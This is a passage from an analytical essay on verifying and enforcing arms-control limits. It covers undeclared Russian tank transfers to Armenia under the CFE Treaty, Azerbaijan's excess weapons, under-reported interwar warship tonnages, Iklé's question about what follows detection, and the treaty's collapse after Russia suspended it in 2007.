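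Sergounin's *Military–technical cooperation between the CIS member states* lists the states' shares of tanks in the area of application. Russia could have 6,400, Ukraine 4,080, Belarus 1,800, Moldova 210, and Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia 220 each. These add up to 13,150, the number the Soviet Union could have kept after its reductions.

The republics had divided the ceilings but could not agree how to share the duty to destroy the surplus. The weapons were also very unevenly spread. The table compares the tanks that the Soviet Union declared on the territory of the three Caucasian republics with the figures the new states first gave for their own armies.

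| State | Soviet tanks there in 1990 | First declaration | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Armenia | 258 | 77 (1993) | 220 |
| Azerbaijan | 391 | 134 (1992) | 220 |
| Georgia | 850 | 77 (1992) | 220 |
| Total | 1,499 | 288 | 660 |

The first declarations listed over 1,200 fewer tanks than the Soviet figures. Many of the missing tanks had gone to Russia or stayed with Russian garrisons in the region. Others had burned in the wars that broke out there, or armed groups had taken them. To check the declarations, the other parties needed to know how many tanks were in each category.

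Russia had to report the equipment it handed over from the old Soviet army. But *Accounting for TLE Among the Successor States* reports that when Armenia submitted its lists in January 1993, they did not match the numbers of weapons Russia had listed as transferred to Armenia. Armenia explained that some of the equipment the departing army had left behind lacked essential parts, and implied that it would neither account for this equipment nor destroy it. The Joint Consultative Group discussed the discrepancy but could not resolve it.

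Russia and Armenia may both have been describing the same hulks truthfully. A tank without an engine still counted as a tank under the treaty until its owner destroyed it by one of the approved methods, which cost money. Russia avoided that expense by listing the tank as transferred, and Armenia avoided it by refusing to list it as received. Together, the three new republics rejected several hundred tanks, armoured vehicles and guns as unusable.

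The Azerbaijani figures show a similar gap. Minasian, in *Arms Control in the Southern Caucasus*, cites a Russian defence ministry directive of June 1992 that transferred 237 tanks to Azerbaijan. Azerbaijan declared 134 tanks that August, which according to his table includes combat losses, and 278 in 1993. Minasian writes from Yerevan and favours the Armenian side, but his source for the directive is an Azerbaijani researcher.

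Some weapons changed hands without any agreement between governments. Sergounin reports that in 1992 Georgians seized army depots in Tbilisi and Akhaltsikhe. The Russian military district later recovered the depots but not the vehicles. In Azerbaijan, according to Minasian, impoverished officers sold part of their army's stock. A seizure or a private sale leaves no transfer document, so even two honest governments could have disagreed about the numbers.

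### The deliveries to Armenia

The best-documented secret transfer, from Russia to Armenia, became public through Russian domestic politics. In February 1997, General Lev Rokhlin, who chaired the defence committee of the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, disclosed that the Russian military had given Armenia 84 T-72 tanks and 50 infantry fighting vehicles. In early April he presented a much longer list to a closed session of the Duma. Someone leaked it, and the newspaper *Sovetskaya Rossiya* printed a summary on 3 April. Rokhlin valued the deliveries, made between 1993 and 1996, at about $1 billion, for which Armenia had paid nothing.

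Anthony (1998), in *Russia and the Arms Trade*, reproduces the main items:

- 84 T-72 tanks
- 50 BMP-2 and four BMP-1 infantry vehicles
- 72 guns and howitzers of 122 or 152 millimetres, and 18 Grad rocket launchers
- eight launchers for Scud ballistic missiles, with 32 missiles
- 27 vehicles of the Krug anti-aircraft system, with 349 missiles
- 945 anti-tank missiles and 200 shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles
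- 7,910 assault rifles, 1,847 pistols and 306 sub-machine-guns

Only the first three entries, 228 items in all, clearly fell under the CFE ceilings. The treaty did not limit the Scuds, although a neighbour might have feared them more than the tanks.

Another table in Anthony's book cites the same newspaper summary but gives 74 tanks instead of 84. The 74 is probably a mistake, because both tables give the same figures for armoured vehicles and artillery, and Bailes and colleagues also give 84 tanks.

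The Jamestown Foundation's *Snowballing Revelations on Russian Arms Deliveries to Armenia*, written that April, reports a television interview in which Rokhlin described the routes. He said the weapons had travelled by air from Siberia and the Volga region, by sea from the port of Novorossiisk, and overland from the North Caucasus. The last two routes would have passed through Georgia, where Russia had bases. Revaz Adamia, chairman of the Georgian parliament's defence commission, said that Georgian soldiers had detected some of the shipments and tried but failed to stop them. Anthony, by contrast, understood that most of the equipment came from the stocks of Russian forces already stationed in the Caucasus. Transfers of that kind could be harder to detect, because a garrison in Armenia could hand over tanks without anything crossing a border.

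Rokhlin blamed the former defence minister Pavel Grachev, the former chief of the General Staff Mikhail Kolesnikov, and Fyodor Reut, who had commanded the Russian forces in the region. Grachev's successor, Igor Rodionov, confirmed the disclosures and asked how anyone could "secretly arm a CIS country behind the back of another". Armenia and Azerbaijan both belonged to the CIS, the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics. The deliveries had continued into Rodionov's first months in office before he moved to stop them.

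In Armenia's first public response, its defence minister, Vazgen Sarkisian, said on television that the "ruckus" was meant to weaken the Armenian army, without addressing the facts. The Jamestown Foundation noted that the government had not explicitly denied the deliveries. However, Armenia's reports to the Joint Consultative Group amounted to a denial, because they showed no deliveries of treaty-limited weapons from Russia since 1993.

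Azerbaijan's president, Heydar Aliyev, sent Boris Yeltsin three requests for an investigation. After a long debate, the Duma passed a resolution on 11 April that urged Yeltsin to enforce the law on arms exports, and asked the prosecutor general to investigate unauthorised transfers and the audit office to examine the finances. The Jamestown Foundation's *Duma Equivocates, Rodionov Condemns Illicit Arms Supplies to Armenia* calls the resolution toothless. Rokhlin's draft had been much stronger, but Armenia's supporters among the nationalists, Communists and democrats had weakened it.

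Russia, Armenia and Azerbaijan also set up a joint commission. Anthony found that it had still not begun work in August 1997. Minasian says that the commission, made up of representatives of the three defence ministries, failed to prove that the transfers were illegal and found no evidence of wrongdoing. He cites no report from the commission. Two of the three ministries represented the supposed supplier and recipient, so the commission's failure to find wrongdoing is weak evidence that there was none.

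### Division of property or secret supply?

Minasian defends the deliveries mainly as the last stage of dividing the Soviet army's property, a process that in Armenia's case lasted until late 1996. In his view, they were based on bilateral agreements and did not breach the OSCE and United Nations embargoes on arms for the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region of Azerbaijan that had declared independence. He adds that Azerbaijan had taken far more Soviet equipment than Armenia, and sooner.

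That may answer the charge about the embargo, but it does not explain the omission from the declarations. The CFE Treaty required a state to report its tanks, whether it had bought, inherited or captured them. Rodionov, the Russian defence minister, also called the deliveries secret, which is hard to reconcile with an orderly division of property, although he could have gained from blaming his predecessor. Anthony warns that accusations of illicit arms deals were commonly used in Russian power struggles at the time, but adds that this did not make them unfounded.

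The government in Moscow may not have known about the shipments. Bailes and colleagues report that the first accounts described them as made without its authorisation or knowledge. Control over stocks had been poor since the Soviet collapse. According to Anthony, the heads of 11 departments of the joint military command founded a trading corporation in December 1991. Decrees in 1992 banned servicemen from commerce and regulated the sale of surplus equipment, but military prosecutors later found that officers were systematically violating them. A government with poor control over its stocks could unknowingly send its treaty partners a false declaration.

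### Was Armenia over its limit?

In a statement to the Joint Consultative Group in April 1997, Azerbaijan's deputy defence minister accused Armenia of keeping weapons in Nagorno-Karabakh. The table adds the figures from that statement to what Armenia declared at the end of 1995.

| | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Armenia's declaration | 102 | 218 | 225 |
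| Alleged Russian deliveries | 84 | 54 | 90 |
| Declaration plus deliveries | 186 | 272 | 315 |
| Alleged to be in Nagorno-Karabakh | 253 | 278 | 298 |
| Declaration plus Karabakh | 355 | 496 | 523 |
| Limit | 220 | 220 | 285 |

With the Russian tanks, Armenia would have had 186, still 34 below its limit. But another 90 artillery pieces would have put it 30 over its artillery limit, and it would also have been 52 over in armoured combat vehicles. If the weapons in Karabakh belonged to Armenia, it exceeded all three limits by a wide margin.

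The two allegations probably overlap, so adding them to get 439 tanks would count some tanks twice. Armenia may have sent some of the Russian tanks to Karabakh, where Azerbaijan then counted them. Azerbaijan's figure may also include tanks captured from its own forces. Azerbaijan reported losing 186 tanks in the war, and Arkady Ter-Tadevosian, a former commander of the Karabakh forces, told Minasian that they had captured more than 100.

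Even the total of 186 assumes that none of the delivered tanks were already among the 102. Armenia had declared 77 tanks at the start of 1993 and later claimed to have lost 52 in the fighting. If it lost all 52 after that declaration, it had 25 left and needed another 77 to reach 102 by the end of 1995. If it lost them all earlier, it needed only 25 more. Captured tanks could explain either number, and so could most of the Russian deliveries. Armenia's total might therefore have been roughly right, with only the origin of the tanks concealed. The treaty did not require a report naming the supplier, which would have distinguished between these possibilities.

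Tanks rebuilt from wrecks made the count even less certain. Bailes and colleagues describe a 2001 dispute in which Armenia told the other parties that it had assembled additional T-54 and T-55 tanks from parts found where its army had clashed with Azerbaijan's in 1992–94. Azerbaijan objected that the tanks Armenia had reported lost were all T-72s. Armenia replied that the rebuilt tanks had been Azerbaijani. If so, a tank that one state had recorded as a combat loss had reappeared in another state's holdings several years later.

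Armenia also reduced its count by moving vehicles to its internal security forces, which were partly exempt from the ceilings. In 1995 it reported reassigning 67 armoured combat vehicles this way, exactly the difference between the 285 it had in January and the 218 it declared in November. Some years later, according to Minasian, Armenia declared 168 infantry fighting vehicles against a sub-limit of 135, then transferred about 60 to its interior ministry. Unlike the Russian deliveries, these moves appeared in Armenia's reports, so other states could ask about them.

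### Georgia and Ukraine: only one side admits it

Georgia had long denied receiving weapons from Russia in the early 1990s. In July 2002, Russia announced that it had supplied 12 helicopters, more than 350 armoured vehicles and other equipment. Georgia denied it again, but within days its defence minister admitted that Russia had sent tanks and trainloads of guns and ammunition. The two countries were by then in open dispute over Chechen fighters on Georgian territory, so Russia had little reason left to support Georgia's denials.

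Minasian gives the Russian defence ministry's inventory for 1992–95. It includes 147 tanks, 169 infantry fighting vehicles, 92 armoured personnel carriers, 263 guns and mortars, and 47,000 small arms, with a total value of $400 million to $600 million. The tanks alone would have fitted under Georgia's limit of 220. The 261 infantry vehicles and carriers would have exceeded the limit for armoured combat vehicles, also 220, if Georgia had held them all at once.

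Georgia declared 77 tanks in 1992 but could not report properly in 1995 because of the civil war. In 1999 it declared 79 tanks and 113 armoured combat vehicles, or 192 in all. Russia said it had delivered 408 such vehicles, which leaves at least 216 unaccounted for. Forces in Abkhazia, a breakaway region on the Black Sea, reportedly captured more than 100 tanks and armoured vehicles from Georgian troops in 1992–93, which would explain perhaps half the gap. The rest could be other losses or undeclared stock, but the figures don't show how much of each.

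In an earlier dispute over Azerbaijan, the supplier denied the transfer. Radio Liberty reported in September 1993 that Ukraine had sent Azerbaijan 85 T-72 tanks, and about 50 T-55s arrived around the same time. When Armenia protested, Ukraine replied that it had only returned tanks after repairing them. Minasian disputes this, arguing that the Soviet army based in Azerbaijan had used T-72s, so the country had no T-55s to send away for repair. After questions from arms control organisations, Azerbaijan admitted the deliveries and notified the other CFE parties. Ukraine also reported 100 tanks to the United Nations.

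In both cases, a government changed its account only after other people produced details. The weapon types were useful evidence because a model new to a country's arsenal is hard to pass off as old stock. Checking types would have helped little in Armenia's case, since Armenia already had T-72s.

### Weapons that no state counted

Several armed groups in the former Soviet Union had tanks but no recognised state. The CFE parties called such weapons "unaccounted-for and uncontrolled" equipment. Bailes and colleagues report that in 2003 the eight successor states still could not account for 1,970 of the items they had promised to destroy or convert. The parties had hardly narrowed the gap since the reduction period ended in 1995, when it was about 2,000.

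Nagorno-Karabakh was the most disputed case. Azerbaijan attributed the weapons there to Armenia. An article in Russia in Global Affairs argues that they belonged instead to the army of the self-declared republic, and that the treaty was difficult to apply to its forces because other states refused to recognise the republic. It says that these forces had captured many of the weapons from Azerbaijan and inherited others from the 366th Motorised Rifle Regiment, a Soviet unit based in the region's capital. Minasian cites military sources who say that almost all of the regiment's equipment was destroyed when its soldiers left in February 1992.

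The legal argument is more convincing for a tank captured from Azerbaijan than for one that came from Armenia's own army. In either case, non-recognition affects only which country should count the tank. The treaty covered every tank in the area of application, but only its parties sent declarations. Azerbaijan could not count or scrap weapons behind the front line, and Armenia said they were not its own. The same article also accuses Azerbaijan of hiding weapons by driving them into the mountains a few hours before inspectors arrived, but it gives no example.

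The Georgian government accused Russia of supplying the separatists in Abkhazia, particularly from its base at Gudauta. Rokhlin said that his investigation had found evidence of Russian deliveries there too, which carries some weight because he was criticising his own country's army. Minasian says that the Abkhaz captured most of their arsenal from Georgian troops. Both accounts could be true of different weapons. In spring 2003, Georgia also claimed that Russia had brought treaty-limited equipment into South Ossetia, another breakaway region, which Russia denied.

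The Soviet 14th Army was based in Transnistria, a strip of Moldova along the Ukrainian border. Sergounin records accusations that Russian forces gave the army's equipment to separatist troops in Tiraspol, the regional capital. Anthony found regular reports that the army had also sold weapons to criminals based in Moscow and Kyiv. Neither gives a number of tanks, so nobody can check these allegations against the declarations.

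Russian garrisons stood close to most of these forces. In early 1996, Russia had about 360 tanks, 750 armoured combat vehicles and 430 artillery pieces in Armenia, Georgia and Moldova. Bailes and colleagues say that Russia kept them there partly to avoid having to reduce them. Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine wanted a ceiling on equipment in conflict areas such as Abkhazia and Karabakh. The Joint Consultative Group agreed on narrower steps, approving a procedure in 1995 for writing off weapons damaged beyond repair and setting rules in July 1997 for visits to assess unaccounted-for equipment. Visits still required the consent of whoever controlled the area. Bailes and colleagues concluded that only political settlements were likely to resolve the problem.

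### The damage below the ceiling

If Russia gave Armenia only the tanks, and Armenia declared none of them, Armenia would not have exceeded its tank ceiling, but the omission would still have undermined the treaty.

An unreported transfer first makes the baseline for later checks unreliable. If the limit is 220 tanks, a state that declares 102 but has 186 can openly buy another 118. Its declaration then shows 220 and every purchase looks lawful, but it has 304. The state can also replace losses with hidden tanks without reporting a delivery, so an observer comparing yearly figures sees no change even if the army has just lost tanks in a campaign.

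Inspecting the supplier does little to expose unreported transfers. The 84 tanks that went to Armenia were 1.3 per cent of Russia's limit in the area but equal to 82 per cent of Armenia's declared total. Russia could truthfully include them in its annual removals, which named no recipient. Inspectors who visited the Russian bases in Armenia in 1999 found them in line with the declared information, but could not have detected tanks that had already gone to the Armenian army.

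Secrecy also damages a neighbour's confidence in figures that are true. After Rokhlin's disclosures, Azerbaijan could not tell whether Armenia had 102 tanks, 186 or 355, so it could not judge whether its own limit of 220 was enough for its defence. It refused to comply with the treaty until the Karabakh question was settled. In 1999 it cited the Russian deliveries when it demanded higher ceilings, and the other parties turned it down. Azerbaijan had other reasons to want more weapons and was already over its limits before the scandal broke, so the deliveries did not cause its refusal to comply. But they gave it an argument that the other parties could not rebut from Armenia's declarations.

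## What did other states do once a limit had been exceeded?

Azerbaijan refused to comply with the CFE Treaty until the Karabakh question was settled, which left the other parties with a problem that inspectors could not solve. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had described this problem in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?" Governments were then negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and the debate was mostly about whether instruments could detect a secret explosion. Iklé argued that detection deters violators only if they expect other states to respond in a way that leaves them worse off.

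Iklé had worked out the argument a year earlier for RAND, an American research institute. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) considers four possible consequences of a detected violation: a reaction by world opinion, a political reaction by the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further.

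Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, reports that Iklé thought world opinion was weak because the public soon forgets. He expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and thought the injured government might drop them to protect a policy it valued more. Restoring the military balance would not deter much either, because a violator could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". Iklé therefore wanted states to show in advance that they would go beyond restoring the balance, which would mean higher defence spending and possibly an arms race.

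A little algebra, which is not Iklé's, shows how much depends on the response. Let p be the chance that other states detect a violation and r the chance that they respond once they have. The violator gains G if nobody responds and loses L if somebody does, both compared with keeping to the treaty. On average, a violation pays when:

(1 − pr) × G > pr × L

With 256 faultless visits, the chance of finding an excess at 1 per cent of declared sites is 0.92. If other states are certain to respond, a loss of about a tenth of the possible gain is enough to make cheating unprofitable. If they respond only one time in ten, the loss has to be almost ten times the gain. If they merely restore the balance, the cheater loses nothing, so cheating pays unless both detection and response are certain.

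Roberts adds a difficulty that did not arise in the two-superpower contest Iklé wrote about. In a treaty with many members, one state's cheating may threaten only its neighbours, and the rest have little reason to take on the burden of responding. He notes that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. The CFE Treaty had 30 parties, from Iceland to Kazakhstan.

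### Warships that weighed more than their papers

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited each ship's displacement, which is the weight of the water it pushes aside and equals the ship's own weight. The Washington treaty of 1922 allowed up to 10,000 tons for a cruiser and 35,000 for a battleship. Governments reported the figures for their own ships, and no foreign inspectors checked them.

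| Ship | Declared tons | Actual tons | Excess over declaration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Gorizia*, Italian cruiser | 10,000 | 11,712 | 17% |
| *Scharnhorst*, German battleship | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% |
| *Bismarck*, German battleship | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% |

The German figures come from the German navy. A file note of 18 February 1938, which Harvard Law School holds in translation, records that the battleships had a greater displacement than Germany had reported to the British. Prosecutors at Nuremberg read the tonnages into the record in November 1945, and the French history site PHDN reproduces the transcript. Admiral Erich Raeder, who had commanded the navy, did not dispute the tonnages when he testified the following May.

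In the Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials*, Raeder said that Germany would have few battleships and wanted them to be hard to sink. He said that designers who had not built a heavy warship for many years kept adding internal bulkheads, which made the ships heavier and deeper in the water. This may explain the extra weight, but not why Germany did not disclose it. The same list includes a much larger battleship, then only planned, with an actual displacement of 56,200 tons against a notified 46,850. The excess is again 20 per cent, which looks more like a policy of under-reporting than a series of unexpected weight increases during construction.

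Germany might not have needed to lie about the *Bismarck*'s displacement. Its 1937 agreement with Britain kept the limit of 35,000 tons but let either side exceed it on grounds of national security if it notified the other. The *Bismarck* could have been lawful if Germany had declared it at 41,700 tons, but Britain would then have been free to design a ship to match. The *Scharnhorst* was under the limit even at its true weight, so Germany broke only the duty to report there.

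Verification failed for the German battleships because the treaties provided no means of weighing a ship and Britain could not easily refute the false figures from a distance. Raeder agreed that any foreign expert who saw the *Scharnhorst* at sea would notice that a planned 10,000-ton ship had become one of 26,000 tons, but 31,300 tons is much harder to tell from 26,000. The best visible clue would have been how deep the hull sat, and Germany had understated that too, by a metre for the *Scharnhorst* and 80 centimetres for the *Bismarck*. In February 1938 neither ship was in service.

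In August 1936 one of the *Gorizia*'s aviation fuel tanks exploded after the ship left Tangier, and it put in at the British base of Gibraltar for repairs. By the usual account, British officials examined the ship in dry dock and concluded that it exceeded 10,000 tons, but their government made no formal complaint. The account is plausible, because a dry dock exposes the whole hull, and a naval architect can work out the displacement from that. The *Gorizia* left within about two weeks and was back in a fleet review by November.

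Britain had reasons to keep quiet. The Washington treaty was due to lapse at the end of that year because Japan had given notice, and the League of Nations had just lifted its sanctions on Italy over the invasion of Ethiopia. A dispute over a cruiser's 1,700 excess tons would have made it harder to repair relations with Italy. Iklé later described the same calculation in general terms.

The naval negotiators had at least considered how to respond. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history site, describes the "escalator clauses" of the later treaties, which let signatories exceed the limits if an outside power built a ship that broke them. An escalator clause is a restorative measure in Iklé's sense, agreed in advance so that nobody has to find the courage to propose it later. But signatories can use it only if they know what the other side has built. While Britain accepted the figure of 35,000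 tons for the *Bismarck*, it saw no excess to respond to. Naval Gazing accepts that cheating was extensive but considers it unfair to dismiss the treaties as ineffective.

### Russia and the flanks

The CFE parties knew in advance that Russia was going to exceed a limit because its defence minister had repeatedly told them. The limit applied to the flank zone, the outermost of the treaty's regions, which in Russia covered the Leningrad and North Caucasus military districts. Russia's inherited share allowed it 700 tanks in active units there, about 11 per cent of the tanks it could have in the whole treaty area, and another 600 in storage.

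The Soviet Union accepted these figures in 1990, when the North Caucasus was an interior district separated from Turkey by Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan. Two years later it was a border region, with wars across the border. In June 1993 the defence minister, Pavel Grachev, declared that the flank limits had to change. According to *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, he wanted 400 tanks, 2,420 armoured combat vehicles and 820 artillery pieces exempted from them so that the army could field another mechanised division.

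The other parties refused. Bailes and colleagues report that Russia then asked its southern neighbours, in 1994, to lower their ceilings so that it could raise its own. Azerbaijan refused at once and Georgia refused later. In December 1994 Russian troops entered Chechnya, in the middle of the restricted district, and Russia's foreign ministry began to call the limits discriminatory.

NATO gave way in September 1995, two months before the limits took effect. In *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*, written that November, the former Soviet military intelligence colonel Stanislav Lunev cites American officials who feared that the whole treaty might collapse if the alliance refused to talk. Norway and Turkey, the NATO members closest to the weapons, had opposed any change. Lunev also suspected a bargain in which Russia sent peacekeepers to Bosnia under American command in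 return for higher limits. He inferred this mainly from the timing, since the defence ministers announced their compromise five days after Boris Yeltsin and Bill Clinton met in New York.

The deadline passed in November with Russia well over its limits. At the review conference of May 1996, the parties adopted the Flank Document. It shrank the flank zone by removing the Pskov region in the north and Volgograd, Astrakhan and part of the Rostov region in the south. The old limits still applied to the smaller zone. Russia also had to meet a new, higher limit across the whole original zone by the end of May 1999.

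| Russia in the original flank zone | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old limit, active and stored | 1,300 | 1,380 | 1,680 |
| Old limit plus Grachev's demand of 1993 | 1,700 | 3,800 | 2,500 |
| Pentagon estimate of holdings, September 1995 | 3,000 | 5,500 | 3,000 |
| New limit from 1999 | 1,800 | 3,700 | 2,400 |

Defenders of the agreement could say that the old zone made no sense after 1991. It was designed for a confrontation between two alliances, one of which no longer existed, and it restricted where a state could put its army on its own soil during a war there. The parties changed the zone by consensus, and in return Russia had to supply more information about its forces in the area. If the Pentagon's estimate was right, Russia's forces were still above the new limit, and it had to move or scrap 1,200 tanks, 1,800 armoured vehicles and 600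 guns to meet it.

The table also supports the less charitable reading. Each new limit is within 100 items of what Grachev had asked for three years earlier. In total he had wanted room for 3,640 more weapons, and Russia got room for 3,540. Russia got nothing when it first asked, then nearly all it had asked for after making plain that it would break the limit, and a general staff could hardly avoid concluding that threatening a breach worked better than asking.

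Both readings seem right. The demand was reasonable enough that the other parties could have met most of it in 1993, with the same military disadvantage and without setting a precedent. By waiting until the deadline, they made the change a concession rather than an amendment. They had enough information, and the uncertainty about how many weapons Russia had in the zone mattered little because every estimate was far above the limit.

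Lunev predicted that the higher limits of 1996 would wreck the strategic balance and put Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan under constant threat. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, but it had suspended the treaty by then, so the war is poor evidence about the effect of those limits.

Georgia, Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Moldova feared that Russia would use the Flank Document to press them, one at a time, into lending it part of their own quotas or accepting "temporary" deployments. According to Bailes and colleagues, the US Senate responded to this concern by attaching conditions when it approved the document in May 1997, based on a finding that Russian forces were in those four countries "without full and complete agreement". A week later, the United States and Azerbaijan issued a joint statement that foreign troops could be on Azerbaijani territory only under a proper agreement. The larger powers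 had settled their dispute partly at the smaller states' risk, and the Senate tried to limit that risk afterwards through its conditions.

### Azerbaijan's 738 extra weapons

Azerbaijan's excess appeared in its own declarations:

| Declared by Azerbaijan | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Total above the limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1993 | 278 | 338 | 294 | 185 |
| 1995 | 285 | 835 | 343 | 738 |
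| 1999 | 262 | 331 | 303 | 171 |
| 2003 | 220 | 210 | 282 | 0 |
| Limit from November 1995 | 220 | 220 | 285 | |

The limits were not yet binding in 1993, but Azerbaijan was supposed to cut its arsenal over the next two years. Instead, it declared almost 500 more armoured vehicles at the end of that period than at the start. The Jamestown Foundation's *War of Words Over Arms* reports that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress in 1996 that Azerbaijan had destroyed nothing by the deadline. According to the agency, Armenia exceeded its declared limit in one category by 33 items.

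Some of the Azerbaijani surplus may have existed only on paper. Bailes and colleagues describe it as equipment that Azerbaijan could not account for, because it had been destroyed or the Karabakh forces had taken it. Officials in both countries wanted to count combat losses towards their obligations, which the treaty did not allow. Azerbaijan claimed to have lost 186 tanks, 110 armoured combat vehicles and 74 artillery pieces. Even if the 1995 figures still included all of these and the other parties had agreed to subtract them, Azerbaijan would have been under its limits for tanks and artillery but still 505 over for armoured combat vehicles.

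An excess of 738 was about 1 per cent of the 70,000 ground weapons that the treaty allowed the eastern group of states. To a government in Paris or Oslo, it was a nuisance. But Armenia's limits for the same three categories add up to 725, so its neighbour's excess was larger than the entire ground arsenal Armenia was allowed. Roberts's point about multilateral treaties applies especially well here, because the only state with a strong motive to respond was small and itself in violation.

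The other states responded mildly. They sympathised with countries that had just been at war, but they raised the matter in the Joint Consultative Group. In October 1997 the American delegation presented the group with a list of findings against Armenia and Azerbaijan. The delegation said that Azerbaijan had too many tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery pieces and bridge-laying vehicles, and had not met its obligations on inspections, reporting its units and notifying deliveries. It also questioned the number of weapons Armenia had admitted it needed to destroy, and raised the Russian deliveries.

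The declared excess disappeared over the next few years. Azerbaijan's figures were within its limits on 1 January 2000 and Armenia's a year later. The quiet diplomacy may have helped, but the totals do not show whether Azerbaijan destroyed the 615 armoured combat vehicles it had declared above its limit in 1995, wrote them off as wrecks, or moved them somewhere it did not report. Azerbaijan also came within its limits even though the Karabakh dispute was still unsettled.

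*Moscow CFE Kill Threatens Caucasus Stability* (Weitz, 2015) cites a January 2014 report in which the State Department found that both countries were over their quotas again and had failed to report all their holdings and activities. The department also found that Armenia had forces on Azerbaijani territory without Azerbaijan's consent. Weitz adds that no NATO country had made the matter a priority in recent years.

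Caucasus Watch's *Armenia and Azerbaijan in violation of European Armed Forces Treaty* reports that the US State Department's findings for 2019 were much the same. Armenia still had too many armoured infantry fighting vehicles, and Azerbaijan still exceeded its equipment limits. The State Department also found that Azerbaijan had failed to give notice of at least one major exercise, as the Vienna Document required. The findings were reported in April 2020. That September the two countries went to war over Karabakh, and Azerbaijan won.

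American officials had intermittently reported violations by the same two states for nearly a quarter of a century, and neither state seems to have suffered much as a result. Iklé wanted evidence that the public would see as authoritative and impartial. Roberts explains that by 2001 many American allies no longer trusted Washington to provide it, after disputed charges such as the claim that the Soviet Union's allies had used the toxin "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. He also suspects that some allies found it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it. Nobody could use that excuse in 1995, because Azerbaijan itself had supplied the evidence.

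### Bosnia, where outsiders had leverage

The Florence Agreement of June 1996 applied the CFE Treaty's method to the countries that had just fought in Bosnia. Yugoslavia, Croatia, and Bosnia with its two constituent entities accepted ceilings on the same five categories of weapons, exchanged data and admitted inspectors. The ceilings for Yugoslavia, Croatia and Bosnia were in the ratio 5:2:2.

Republika Srpska, the Serb entity in Bosnia, reportedly declared too few weapons at first and overused exemptions, which would have left it with little to destroy. It raised its figures under pressure from Western governments and the OSCE, which oversaw the agreement. By the end of the reduction period on 31 October 1997, the parties had destroyed about 6,600 heavy weapons.

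If that account is right, outside pressure corrected a false declaration within about a year, something it failed to do in Azerbaijan's case in four years. But the conditions were exceptional. A NATO-led force of tens of thousands of soldiers was in the country and supervised the sites where the Bosnian armies kept their heavy weapons, so the soldiers could check a low declaration against what they saw. The United States was also arming and training the army of the other entity, the Bosniak-Croat Federation. The Bosnian Serbs could expect that army to grow stronger if the agreement failed, which is close to the punitive response that Iklé had in mind.

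These influences are difficult to separate. The Bosnian Serb leadership may have yielded to diplomatic argument, the prospect of aid, or the troops nearby. In the Caucasus, the CFE parties could offer only diplomatic argument on any scale.

### How the CFE Treaty ended

By the late 1990s the parties agreed that the treaty needed rewriting, because its ceilings still applied to two groups of states and members of the eastern group were joining NATO. In Istanbul in November 1999, the 30 parties signed the Agreement on Adaptation, which replaced the group ceilings with national and territorial ones. It also allowed a state to keep treaty-limited weapons on another's territory only with the host's explicit consent or under a UN Security Council resolution.

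That clause mattered most to Georgia and Moldova, which had Russian troops they wanted to leave. On 17 November, two days before the signing, Russia promised Georgia to cut its heavy weapons there to about a brigade's worth by the end of 2000 and to close two of its four bases by the middle of 2001. Bailes and colleagues trace what followed:

- Russia made the promised weapons reductions on time.
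- It handed over the Vaziani base, near Tbilisi, on 29 June 2001.
- It missed the deadline for Gudauta, in Abkhazia. In November 2001 it announced that it had dismantled the base and withdrawn the troops, but Georgia disputed this because Russia had neither transferred the base formally nor let anyone check properly.
- For the other two bases, Akhalkalaki and Batumi, Georgia proposed a withdrawal over three years and Russia one over 14. Russia eventually left both in 2007.

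The NATO members refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia had withdrawn completely from Georgia and Moldova. Their argument was good, because the treaty's main benefit to small states was a clause requiring the host's consent to foreign troops. Ratifying the treaty while Russian troops stayed in Moldova against its government's wishes would have made that clause worthless from the start.

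But the refusal left the 1990 treaty in force, with ceilings that still counted Poland and Hungary in the group opposite NATO. The three Baltic states joined the alliance without belonging to the treaty. Russia, which had ratified the adapted treaty in 2004, could complain that ten countries had joined NATO since 1999 and that it alone was living under outdated flank limits. By 2007 the remaining disagreement in Georgia was over the base at Gudauta, and NATO arguably gave up a useful treaty over that base and a garrison in Moldova.

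On 12 December 2007 Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). The treaty allows a state to withdraw on 150 days' notice but has no clause on suspension, so the other parties regarded this as a breach. Russia stopped sending data about its forces west of the Urals and turned inspectors away. The other parties called on it to return, kept to the treaty, and went on sending Russia their data for almost four years.

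After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent and established large bases in both, which ended any realistic hope for the adapted treaty. The NATO members, joined by Georgia and Moldova, did not stop giving Russia their data until November 2011. Russia kept attending the Joint Consultative Group until March 2015, when it walked out and accused NATO of breaking the treaty in practice.

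Weitz calls the mild reaction of 2007 a serious mistake that encouraged further violations. He attributes it partly to the state of the Russian army, which was large but weak and did not seem likely to threaten anyone. His charge is hard to test. Russia went to war eight months after suspending the treaty, and an earlier end to the data exchange seems unlikely to have kept it out of Georgia. When Western governments finally stopped sending Russia data in 2011, they only matched what Russia had already done, which left it no worse off than if everyone had stopped together.

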